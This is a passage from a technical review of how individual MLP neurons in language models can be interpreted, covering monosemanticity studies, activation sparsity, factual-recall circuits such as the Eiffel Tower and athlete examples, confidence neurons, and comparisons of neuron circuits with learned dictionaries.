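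The descriptions could be much more reliable than this, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error is more common. If half of the test passages activate the neuron, a judge who misses 10% of those passages but is right every time they predict an activation also gets 95% accuracy.

Random text is also an easy comparison. If a Colorado neuron were described only as "US states", the description would still separate passages about Colorado from random text very well. Testing it on passages about Utah would show that it was too broad. A description that listed two unrelated meanings could also pass the comparison with random text, so the 95% figure does not estimate how many neurons have one meaning.

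*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a similar test to 100 random neurons in each model it examined. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its top examples, then classified 20 new examples, half of which activated the neuron. Its accuracy was 86.6% for a model designed to keep only the strongest activations. This was 43% higher, in relative terms, than its accuracy for an ordinary model with the same loss. That implies about 61% for the ordinary model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

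An ordinary model's neurons scored about 61% in one study and 95% in another, but the studies used different models and different tests. Tigges and colleagues used agents that could run experiments, while the other study used a small language model working from top examples. The other study's test also included some weaker activations, since it chose active examples in proportion to their strength. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) summarises the team's descriptions as predicting and simulating *strong* activations, an important qualification.

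Tigges and colleagues' simulation test is more informative because it requires the judge to use a neuron's description to predict how active the neuron will be on each token. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. Replacing the neuron's activations with the judge's predicted ones repaired 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair at best. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what the model uses the neurons for, at least when they are strongly active.

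The team also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that makes this possible must identify something that activates the neuron. But like feature visualisation in image models, this test doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds, less strongly, to other things.

### More neurons per token in larger models

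Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model, so inneratom-ai tested 23, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In Gemma 3 and the three other model families without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons to stay within that limit, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
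| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a complete explanation of how the largest Gemma model predicted one token would have to include 286,000 neurons.

The replication also suggests that the 92.2% figure makes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B look sparser than it is. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. This implies that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons per layer, more than the 320 that remained in all the other chosen experts combined. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That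 is still a small share, so the main result holds, but the percentage depends a lot on where researchers apply the cut.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sent only legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons would all seem to be about law, even if some would also have responded to poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from sorting the tokens beforehand.

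The effect is real in a sense, because the router is part of the model and the neurons receive only those tokens, but it makes results from expert neurons a poor guide to ordinary models. inneratom-ai haven't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The effect may be smaller in that model, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

### Text that nobody tested

The songs, dates and briefcases in Bolukbasi's study show why the choice of text matters. testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and lists several kinds of text on which its descriptions might fail:

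- patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated environment;
- strings of random words;
- rare tokens that are known to make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training;
- malicious prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

Researchers could test this by measuring how well descriptions based on ordinary text predict activations on these other kinds of text. testingthewaters suggests that, at a minimum, an explanation should help us predict a model's behaviour better than we could by just reading the prompt.

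The sparsity result needs the same check. If weak activations matter mainly on unusual text, removing them would barely change the average loss on ordinary text. This may not happen, but the published averages can't rule it out.

### How one neuron can pass and fail

The count also depends on how finely researchers divide a neuron's responses. Liu, Miao and colleagues (*NeuronScope*, 2026) used language models to list the conditions under which a neuron was strongly active, split them into their smallest separate parts and group similar parts. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in the layers they examined in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

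| Study | Model | Activations considered | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary transformers of 1 to 64 layers | Strongest | One rule explains at least 80% | About 35% of neurons |
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Top and random excerpts | Predictions correlate at 0.8 or more | 0.3 to 0.6% of neurons |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Strong | Number of separate concepts | 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron |
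| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Mainly strong, poles separate | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% of poles |

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron's 50 strongest positive activations are all on "Colorado", the next 200 are on other western states, and thousands of weak ones follow no pattern, while its strongest negative activations are all in recipes.

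The SoLU raters would probably have passed this neuron, since "Colorado" explains its top examples. Cammarata's audit would count two poles with one main function each. Liu and colleagues' method might count Colorado and the other states as two concepts. "Colorado" would be a poor explanation by Huang and colleagues' standard, which counts any activation above zero. Someone who looked at the whole neuron would say it responds to western states and recipes.

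**Strong or all activations.** This is probably the most important choice. One SoLU rater seems to have halved the share of ordinary neurons that passed just by taking weak activations more seriously. The sparsity results are a good reason to concentrate on strong activations when explaining what a model does on typical text, but they don't justify saying that a neuron has one meaning without adding "when it is strongly active".

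GPT-2's neurons have no gates and are never strongly negative, so Bills and colleagues lost little by looking only for high activations. Modern gated neurons can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Liu and colleagues collected text that produced large activation values, which seems to leave out strongly negative activations, so their counts for whole neurons might be even higher if they included them. When Shabalin and Piotrowski separated positive from negative activations, they found that neurons' top activations were about as interpretable as those of transcoder items, although neurons usually score worse on automated measures.

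The number of meanings a neuron has depends on whether related concepts are counted separately. Liu and colleagues give "contextual causation" and "prepositional usage" as two separate meanings that one neuron might have. A neuron that responds to the word "from" could have both, since "from" is a preposition that sometimes introduces a cause. Cammarata would probably call this one job with an offshoot. Neither way of counting is wrong, but only the second could put the share of neurons with one meaning near 90%.

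Shone and Dunlap avoid part of this problem by asking whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have several meanings in different contexts, because they counted individual activations instead of neurons.

Finding patterns in 80% of BERT's units is less impressive given that the figure for random directions was 82%. Huang and colleagues also found little advantage over a random baseline when they tried to detect the concept in each explanation from a weighted sum of several neurons' activations. Using the 16 neurons whose explanations were closest to the concept gave an F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, of 0.73 out of 1. Using 16 random neurons from a layer gave 0.69, so the explanations hardly helped in choosing groups of that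 size.

Better tools and newer models must also account for some of the change since 2023, but these studies don't show how much each contributed. Running the 2026 methods on GPT-2 XL would help separate their effects. inneratom-ai are planning a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure. The study could also show how far the figure falls when the judges consider weak activations.

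## From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris": what a neuron detects and what it adds

To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", a language model has to recognise the phrase, look up the city and make the right word more likely. Researchers can describe a neuron at each step by the inputs that activate it or by the vector it adds to the residual stream. So even a neuron that activated only on "Eiffel Tower" and promoted only "Paris" could be described as representing either the landmark or the city.

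Nanda used the Eiffel Tower example to illustrate a factual recall circuit, not to report an experiment. The neuron-level evidence for each step comes from similar cases.

| Step | Main cases studied | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a phrase | "social security" and 20 other two-word phrases | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Looking up a fact | The sports of 1,500 athletes | Pythia 2.8B |
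| Adding the answer | "John" in two unrelated facts | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) changed the output weights of one MLP layer so that a GPT model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This is good evidence that an MLP layer can determine the answer. But the edit changed the layer as a whole, so it isn't evidence about single neurons. Some researchers also suspect that such edits leave the original fact in place and override it with a stronger one.

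### Recognising the phrase

The token "Tower" could also end "Trump Tower" or "Sears Tower", so the model has to combine it with the token before. The model can also need to combine tokens to recognise a single word. "Harvard" is one token when it follows a space, but otherwise becomes "Har" and "vard".

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched seven Pythia models for neurons that represent phrases and other features. Its method, sparse probing, trains a classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. If the classifier succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron may be enough to identify the feature, but if it needs three, the feature may be spread over several neurons.

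Trying every combination would usually take too long, since a layer of 8,000 neurons contains about 85 billion sets of three. For larger searches, the team started with the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. They then repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

The 21 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", mean something quite different from their separate words. The neurons had to distinguish each phrase from pairs that shared only one of its words, such as "social media" and "national security". Many single neurons did this almost perfectly. But when Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on a much wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

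One of these neurons, in the smallest model, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who read only those examples would probably have concluded that the neuron detects a piece of German spelling.

The team found that several such neurons could together identify a phrase. Three neurons in one layer all responded to "social security" and mostly did not respond to pairs containing only one of the words. Each also responded to other things, sometimes more strongly, but these differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination the team observed. This is a real case of the earlier hypothetical, in which only the sum of three neurons' activations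 identifies "Eiffel Tower".

Phrases are particularly well suited to superposition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for each to have a neuron, but only one pair can end at any given token. Two phrases are therefore never active together, which avoids the main source of errors in the toy models. Because they suit superposition so well, phrases are also a demanding test of whether transcoder items are cleaner than neurons.

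Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. It is good evidence that some phrases have no neuron of their own, and recursive generalization doesn't obviously link "prime factors" to "International Coven". It is weaker evidence about how the model works, because later layers may not use a sum that researchers can read. The team also argued from the weights that superposition is most common in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect: neurons there tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as in an idealised model of phrase detection.

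### Neurons for a whole context

Sparse probing also found single neurons that seemed to have one meaning. Most were in the middle layers and responded to a whole context, such as French text, US patent documents or code in the programming language Go. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, many of which use the same keyword. The neuron may therefore help later layers interpret a token that has different uses in different languages.

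The team tested these neurons by fixing their activations at zero. In the smallest model, removing the French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8% on average and left other text nearly unaffected. Removing a single neuron in the largest model raised the error by only 0.2%. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest, so other neurons may perform much of the same function.

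Contexts plausibly get their own neurons because sharing a neuron would cause more interference for contexts than for phrases. A passage of French activates the French feature on hundreds of tokens in a row, alongside many other features, and superposition works best for features that are rarely active.

Even these neurons don't match their labels exactly. The French neuron also responds to French names in text written in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't respond to comments inside code. If a neuron like the French one responds to "Eiffel" in an English sentence, it might make French places more likely before the model has identified the tower. Gurnee and colleagues think the neurons are probably monosemantic, but stress that a very rare second meaning would be extremely hard to rule out.

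*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) helps explain how a neuron can respond to a whole passage. It studies first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 Small whose attention is spread widely and depends little on content. Their combined output is close to a weighted sum over the surrounding text. Using this approximation, Gibson found hundreds of context-sensitive neurons in the first layer from the model's weights and a single sample text. Where such neurons appear depends partly on the architecture. Pythia couldn't have them in its first layer, because its attention and MLP layers run in parallel and the first MLP layer receives only the current token.

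Some contexts and facts about people had their own neurons only in models above a certain size, while phrases needed about as many neurons in large models as in small ones. If that pattern continued, a larger model would be no more likely to have an "Eiffel Tower" neuron, though it might be more likely to have one for some fact about the tower.

Some neurons made more sense once the team looked at their outputs. One group responded to punctuation at the ends of sentences, and its top-activating examples alone would have suggested only that it detected where sentences end. The neurons' output vectors also made most capitalised words more likely and most lower-case words less likely. The main exceptions were lower-case words such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help to write web addresses.

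### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Mor Geva and colleagues (2021), presented an influential theory that treats each neuron as an entry in a memory. The key is the neuron's input weights, which determine what it responds to, and the value is its output vector. In Gurnee and colleagues' summary of the theory, neurons respond to particular input features and change the probabilities of the next words accordingly.

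On this account, a neuron is a rule that adds its value when the input matches its key. The simplest way to store our example would be a single neuron whose key matches "Eiffel Tower" and whose value promotes "Paris". But the theory equally allows several neurons to store a fact together. For example, ten neurons could each respond to many landmarks, and their values could add up to "Paris" only for the Eiffel Tower.

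Damai Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the simpler kind of storage in BERT. They searched for neurons that contributed to the right answer across several wordings of the same question, and called them knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

Jingcheng Niu and colleagues (2024) replied in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that this account is at best an oversimplification. They showed that the same editing methods could change how a model handled grammar, which few people would call factual knowledge. They accept that MLP weights may store complex and readable patterns but deny that these patterns amount to knowledge. They think explaining factual recall also requires studying attention.

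The main question is how far the effect of an edit has to carry over. Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome", but the model still directs someone who wants to visit the tower to France. The edit has changed which word follows a phrase, but not what the model represents about the tower. For the claim about neurons, whether a neuron does the same job in other contexts matters more than whether we call the stored pattern knowledge. An effect on one fact is not enough to show that it does.

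### An attempt to explain the lookup

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind led by Nanda tried to explain factual recall neuron by neuron in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They prompted Pythia 2.8B with text such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

They first removed the parts of the model that the task didn't need. For athletes whose names are two tokens long, such as Michael Jordan, the first two attention layers add information about "Michael" to the vector for "Jordan". Five MLP layers with about 10,000 neurons each then convert each name into a sport, which can be read from the stream with a weighted sum. Attention heads in later layers copy the sport to the end of the prompt. The five MLP layers gave the right sport for 86% of the names in a filtered set.

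The model can't look up a sport by simply adding evidence from each name. If it did, the total basketball score of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal that of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because both pairs contain the same four names. At least one of the made-up people would look like a basketball player. The model needs to respond to the combination, which a single neuron can do:

activation = ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

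If each name counts as 1 when it is present and 0 otherwise, the activation is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 when only one name is present.

The team first hypothesised that many neurons each do this directly from the raw names. Each neuron would respond to several athletes, and each athlete would activate several neurons, which would add everything the model had learned about that person. Three predictions of this hypothesis failed.

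Two experiments suggest that the neurons don't all work directly from the names. Cutting the connections between the five MLP layers made the predictions noticeably worse, so the layers seem to need each other's results. The team also ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another, whereas neurons working directly from his name should have mattered for all nine. The only pair of facts with even a moderate correlation was the year Jordan entered the NBA and the year of an Olympic Games, perhaps because both answers are years.

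The third test measured how much each neuron responded to the combination of names beyond its response to each name separately:

excess = f(both names) − f(first name only) − f(surname only) + f(neither)

The excess is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the neuron above, and 0 for anything that just adds up evidence. The team studied the neurons that most directly affected the attention head that extracts the sport. The neurons' own non-linear functions accounted for a median of only about 23% of the excess, so earlier layers had evidently combined the names already.

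Under the second hypothesis, early layers would scramble each full name into a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, much as a hash function scrambles data. Later neurons could then respond to a particular set of athletes without also responding to people who shared part of their names.

In its pure form, this hypothesis predicts that no probe can read the sport until the scrambling is over. But a probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger jump between layers 4 and 5. The MLP outputs were also larger for known athletes than for unknown combinations of names, so the early layers had learned about particular people. Later, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) found directions that detect whether a model can recall facts about an entity, which supports the idea that models register whether a name is familiar.

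A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be right. The MLP layers did break up 60 to 70% of the additive structure of the names. But the team found it very hard to think of a result that would refute this weaker version.

### The baseball neuron

Although the lookup as a whole was hard to explain, the team found one neuron that mostly made sense. When they compared a baseball player with another athlete, the neuron was more active for the baseball player in about 89% of pairs. Its output, through a later attention head, made "baseball" more likely and "football" less likely.

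Setting the neuron to its average activation raised the prediction error for baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. This is a large effect for one of roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers.

The neuron partly amplifies a result that earlier layers have already computed, because its input weights and output vector point in similar directions. When the team removed the parts of the input weights that detected existing baseball information, the neuron still picked out the baseball player in 83% of pairs. So it seems to both look up the sport and strengthen an earlier result.

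On ordinary text the neuron was less selective. In news articles it responded to baseball and sometimes to other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia articles it also responded to "External" in "External links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader suggested that the neuron's output could explain the response to "goal". The neuron suppresses American football, and "goal" is evidence against American football because that sport doesn't have goals in the way that soccer does. This shows how an output can connect inputs that seem unrelated, though it doesn't explain the response to "External".

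### Why the team stopped

After six or seven person-months of work, the team had essentially given up on explaining how the MLP layers look up the sport. They suspected the difficulty lay in the task itself. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so it mostly has to memorise each case. A memorised table may lack the intermediate steps that researchers can look for in an algorithm such as addition. The team recommended treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how later layers use the results.

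This is the strongest evidence here that a model's facts may not have a readable explanation neuron by neuron. But the team pointed out that 1,500 facts are too few to determine what 50,000 neurons do. Pythia 2.8B probably stores many more facts in the same layers, and a neuron that looks meaningless in the athlete data might have a clear role in some of the others.

The result also doesn't apply to every stage of factual recall. The team could easily read the sport after the lookup, and could identify the attention heads that used it. They only had trouble explaining how the weights turned a particular name into a particular sport.

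### One word, two Johns

Shone and Dunlap start from what each neuron contributes to the answer. They switched neurons off in open models or moved their outputs to other layers, and tested three common objections to using neurons: that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, that representations change from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

They read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. As Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain in *Circuits Updates* (2026), the J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one linear map for each layer. Researchers can use the map to see which words a direction in the stream tends to promote. Some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey have developed a version that largely leaves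 these out.

The neuron that promotes "John" for both John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, close to the end of the model. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Someone who read the vector without checking the activation's sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

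Whether this neuron has one meaning depends on the test. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several, including whether a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs and whether it plays a single causal role, and that a unit can pass one and fail another. The John neuron seems to play a single causal role without responding to a coherent set of inputs.

This neuron is so close to the output that it may serve only to choose a word, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether "John" refers to a security program or an evangelist. Those are different concepts, and one could object that the output has a single meaning only because English uses the same word for both. The objection would be stronger against an earlier neuron that mixed up the two, because later layers might need to distinguish them.

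Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context activates. They chose neurons for safety tasks based on both what activates them and what they add. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods did. So both what a neuron detects and what it adds seem to be useful in practice.

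### Testing for mixed outputs

Researchers can also test for superposition in a neuron's output vector, because that vector is fixed. If superposition had mixed "John" with an unrelated concept in the vector, the neuron could not promote one without the other, so other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one.

Shone and Dunlap found such mixtures in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is the best evidence so far that neurons do one thing at a time even when their inputs vary, but it depends on the lens. If a vector contained one concept that the lens turns into sensible words and another that has no corresponding word, the second would be easy to miss.

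The result may be compatible with the phrase neurons in Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues showed that those neurons respond to unrelated phrases, but testing which inputs activate a neuron doesn't show what it adds. The neurons might add something that all those phrases have in common, or a mixture that makes sense only when combined with the outputs of other neurons. Applying the J-lens to the three "social security" neurons would test this directly, although they are in early layers, where it is hardest to connect a vector to a word.

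### The same meaning in different layers

For "Paris" to be useful, later layers must be able to read the vector that an earlier layer added. The residual stream carries the vector forward, but the vector's meaning might change along the way. The same direction might represent cities at layer 10 and something else at layer 25. Several earlier studies had found that representations seem to change between layers. If they changed a lot, a neuron's output would need a new interpretation at each layer, and researchers couldn't easily compare neurons in different layers.

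Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and checking whether they had the same effect. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes the Eiffel Tower example easier to explain, since an early neuron and a late one could both contribute to "Paris" using similar directions. The same directions could still carry information about spelling in the early layers and about the answer in the later ones, so the result doesn't mean that the model represents the same things in every layer.

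### Several routes to one answer

Attention heads have to combine the fact with the question. In *Fact Finding*, the "Jordan" token carried information about the sport before the model processed the words "plays the sport of". Similarly, the model may associate the Eiffel Tower with Paris, iron and France before it processes "in the city of".

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this with prompts much like the Eiffel Tower example, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They found several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the right answer add up. To take an invented example for the tower, one mechanism might add 2 points each to "Paris", "France" and "iron" because of the subject, and another might add 2 points each to "Paris", "London" and "Rome" because the question asks for a city. Neither would pick out the answer by itself, but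 together they would give "Paris" 4 points and each of the other words 2.

In this example, the neurons that promote London and Rome would confuse a researcher who expected each neuron to store the fact "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Their behaviour is sensible, though, and describing them by what they add makes their role much clearer.

Having several routes to a fact also makes it hard to remove. Suppose "Paris" leads the next-best answer by 3 points, and five neurons each contribute 1 point to that lead. Switching off one neuron leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same. It takes four to make the model answer wrongly. Google DeepMind measured changes in prediction error as well as accuracy because, it explained, removing one of many contributors can make the right answer less likely without changing which answer comes first.

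Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. For the Eiffel Tower, we might expect neurons for France, landmarks and European capitals, though this example is not from their experiments. They conclude that a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

This result need not contradict *Fact Finding*, because the two projects addressed different questions. Shone and Dunlap ask what each neuron contributes to an answer, while Nanda's team wanted to know how the weights recognise each of 1,500 names and turn it into a sport. One can know that a neuron adds "baseball" without knowing why it responds to George Brett and not to George Smith. The models and tools also differ, so applying the J-lens to the athletes in Pythia 2.8B would be a useful comparison.

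"Related to the fact" is as loose a standard here as it was for the several meanings of one neuron, since almost any neuron about Europe, buildings or travel would count as related to the Eiffel Tower. A blind test would help again. Given a set of neurons, judges could try to pick the right fact from several similar facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and Big Ben.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

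Some neurons change how sure the model is without contributing to any particular answer. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied these in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and called them entropy neurons. Before a transformer predicts a word, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size and then computes a score for each token. Some directions in the stream have almost no direct effect on any token's score. Entropy neurons add large vectors along these directions. This increases the stream's size, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it, which reduces the differences between the scores.

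For example, suppose the only options are "Paris", with a score of 4, and "Rome", with a score of 2. The model gives "Paris" a probability of about 88%. If a confidence neuron doubles the length of the stream, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probability of "Paris" falls to about 73%, though it is still the more likely answer.

Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that raise or lower every token's score according to how common the token is in general. When such a neuron favours common tokens, the model's prediction moves towards the one it would make without any context.

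Confidence neurons don't fit well with the idea that each neuron stands for a property of the input, because their effect is much easier to describe than what they represent. How hard the next word is to predict depends on what the model has learned as well as on the text, so even if a confidence neuron detects this difficulty, it isn't detecting a property of the text alone. Its top-activating examples would probably look like a random mixture of passages, and a list of the words its output vector promotes would reveal little, because the neuron's main effect is on all the scores at once.

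### Neurons that track position or remove information

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Elena Voita and colleagues (2023) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. They found some neurons whose activation depended mostly, or entirely, on a token's position in the text. Smaller models had sets of these neurons that covered different ranges of positions, while larger models tracked position less explicitly.

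Position is a property of the input, so these neurons fit the definition of a feature, even though position is unrelated to what the text is about. If a neuron is active for roughly the first hundred tokens of any document, its top examples may have no words or subject in common. A person or language model given only short excerpts, without their positions, would probably label the neuron unreadable even though it follows a simple rule.

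In some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. These neurons have output vectors, but no known input activates them, so on that text they neither detect nor add anything. Researchers who report what share of neurons are readable therefore need to explain whether they count inactive ones.

Voita and colleagues also found early neurons that respond to particular tokens or short phrases and add vectors that partly remove information about the token that activated them. In our example, a neuron might respond to "Tower" and reduce the information about "Tower" in the stream. This could be useful once the model has recognised the whole phrase, since "Tower" alone is no longer the best guide to what comes next. An auditor who looked only at the inputs would label it a "Tower" neuron, and might expect increasing its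 activation to make the model treat the text as more about towers.

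## Neurons and learned dictionaries compared as units of computation

Training a learned dictionary takes a lot of computation and introduces errors, so researchers need a good reason to prefer its items to the neurons a model already has. The usual reason was that neurons respond to too many things, so circuits built from them would be large and hard to read. Arora and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly not checked this in recent work on circuits, because they hadn't used MLP neuron activations as a baseline. Several teams made the comparison in 2026.

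### Matching verbs to subjects

Arora and colleagues compared circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE items in Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement task. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. For each of the benchmark's four kinds of sentence, the team used 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts to choose a circuit and another 40 to test it.

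They defined the model's preference as its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with no units) / (preference of the full model − preference with no units)

If the full model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone gives 3.6, and averaging every unit gives 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. The team also removed the circuit and kept everything else. They call the resulting ratio completeness, and it should be close to 0. A higher value means that units outside the circuit can also produce the preference.

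About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, and according to the paper's abstract, about 100 can control the behaviour. The model has 458,752 neurons, and the team counted a neuron once for each token at which it mattered. SAE circuits of the same size were no more faithful, even though their units could include the SAE's error term, which contains everything the dictionary missed.

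Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they used the layer's output as the baseline. In this model, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and a neuron's output vector is generally nonzero in all of them. If those values are similar in size, a circuit with 100 of the coordinates keeps only about 2.4% of the squared length of the neuron's contribution, while a circuit that includes the neuron itself keeps all of it. A circuit made of output coordinates therefore has to be large even when a single neuron produces the whole effect. Switching from outputs to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

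The rest of the gap came from how researchers choose the units. Ablating every neuron separately would be slow, so they estimate each one's effect from gradients, which measure how much the preference would change if the activation changed slightly. The older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the singular and plural prompts, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. With this method, the SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than the neuron ones. The newer method, RelP, replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations that fit the current prompt, and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, the neuron circuits were as small as the SAE circuits.

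This is good evidence that neurons can be an efficient unit, but it covers only one grammatical task and one kind of dictionary. The team did not test transcoders. A small circuit can also be hard to read. When the team restricted the connections between neurons as well, they needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80% faithfulness. They say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

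Aaron Mueller and colleagues had already compared SAE items with neurons in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. SAE items were no better than neurons for locating the variables of a computation, and a supervised method did best. The result is discouraging for SAEs, but it is only weak evidence about the neuron claim, because "neurons" there meant the coordinates of a model's hidden vectors, not specifically MLP neurons.

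### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined a task with an intermediate step. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had found these steps in one of their models using cross-layer transcoders, whose items read from one layer and can write to every later one. Arora's team looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

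Their automatic method found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the answer. The team picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six categories as in Anthropic's circuit: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When the team suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

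One neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Surprisingly, adjusting this neuron alone could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions.

The steering results are stronger evidence than the labels, because the team chose the 23 neurons partly for having clear descriptions. The other 234 may be much harder to understand. Even some of the 23 labels are imprecise. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is for words ending in "un". The groups seem to have clearer meanings than some of the neurons in them, as with the 28 addition neurons, where the answer depends on the sum of their contributions.

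Dictionaries can misrepresent intermediate steps in a way that neurons can't. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which researchers knew the true computation. Cross-layer transcoders could rewrite its multi-step circuits as sums of single steps that gave the same outputs. In the Dallas example, such a dictionary would have an item that leads straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", although the model goes through "Texas". Researchers can also choose the wrong neurons, but every neuron they choose is part of the model's own computation.

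### Dictionary items that match neurons

Neurons and dictionary items may be less different than the debate suggests. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced the same behaviour with both, the two methods often seemed to select the same units, so they looked for matches in 13 open transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted an item as matching a neuron pole if the direction it detects and the direction it adds each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's corresponding direction. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance.

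In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, matching items make up from 5.9% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They account for much more of the dictionary's activity, 57.9% to 82.8%, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other items. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for almost none of the activity in the first layers but over half of it from about the middle of the model.

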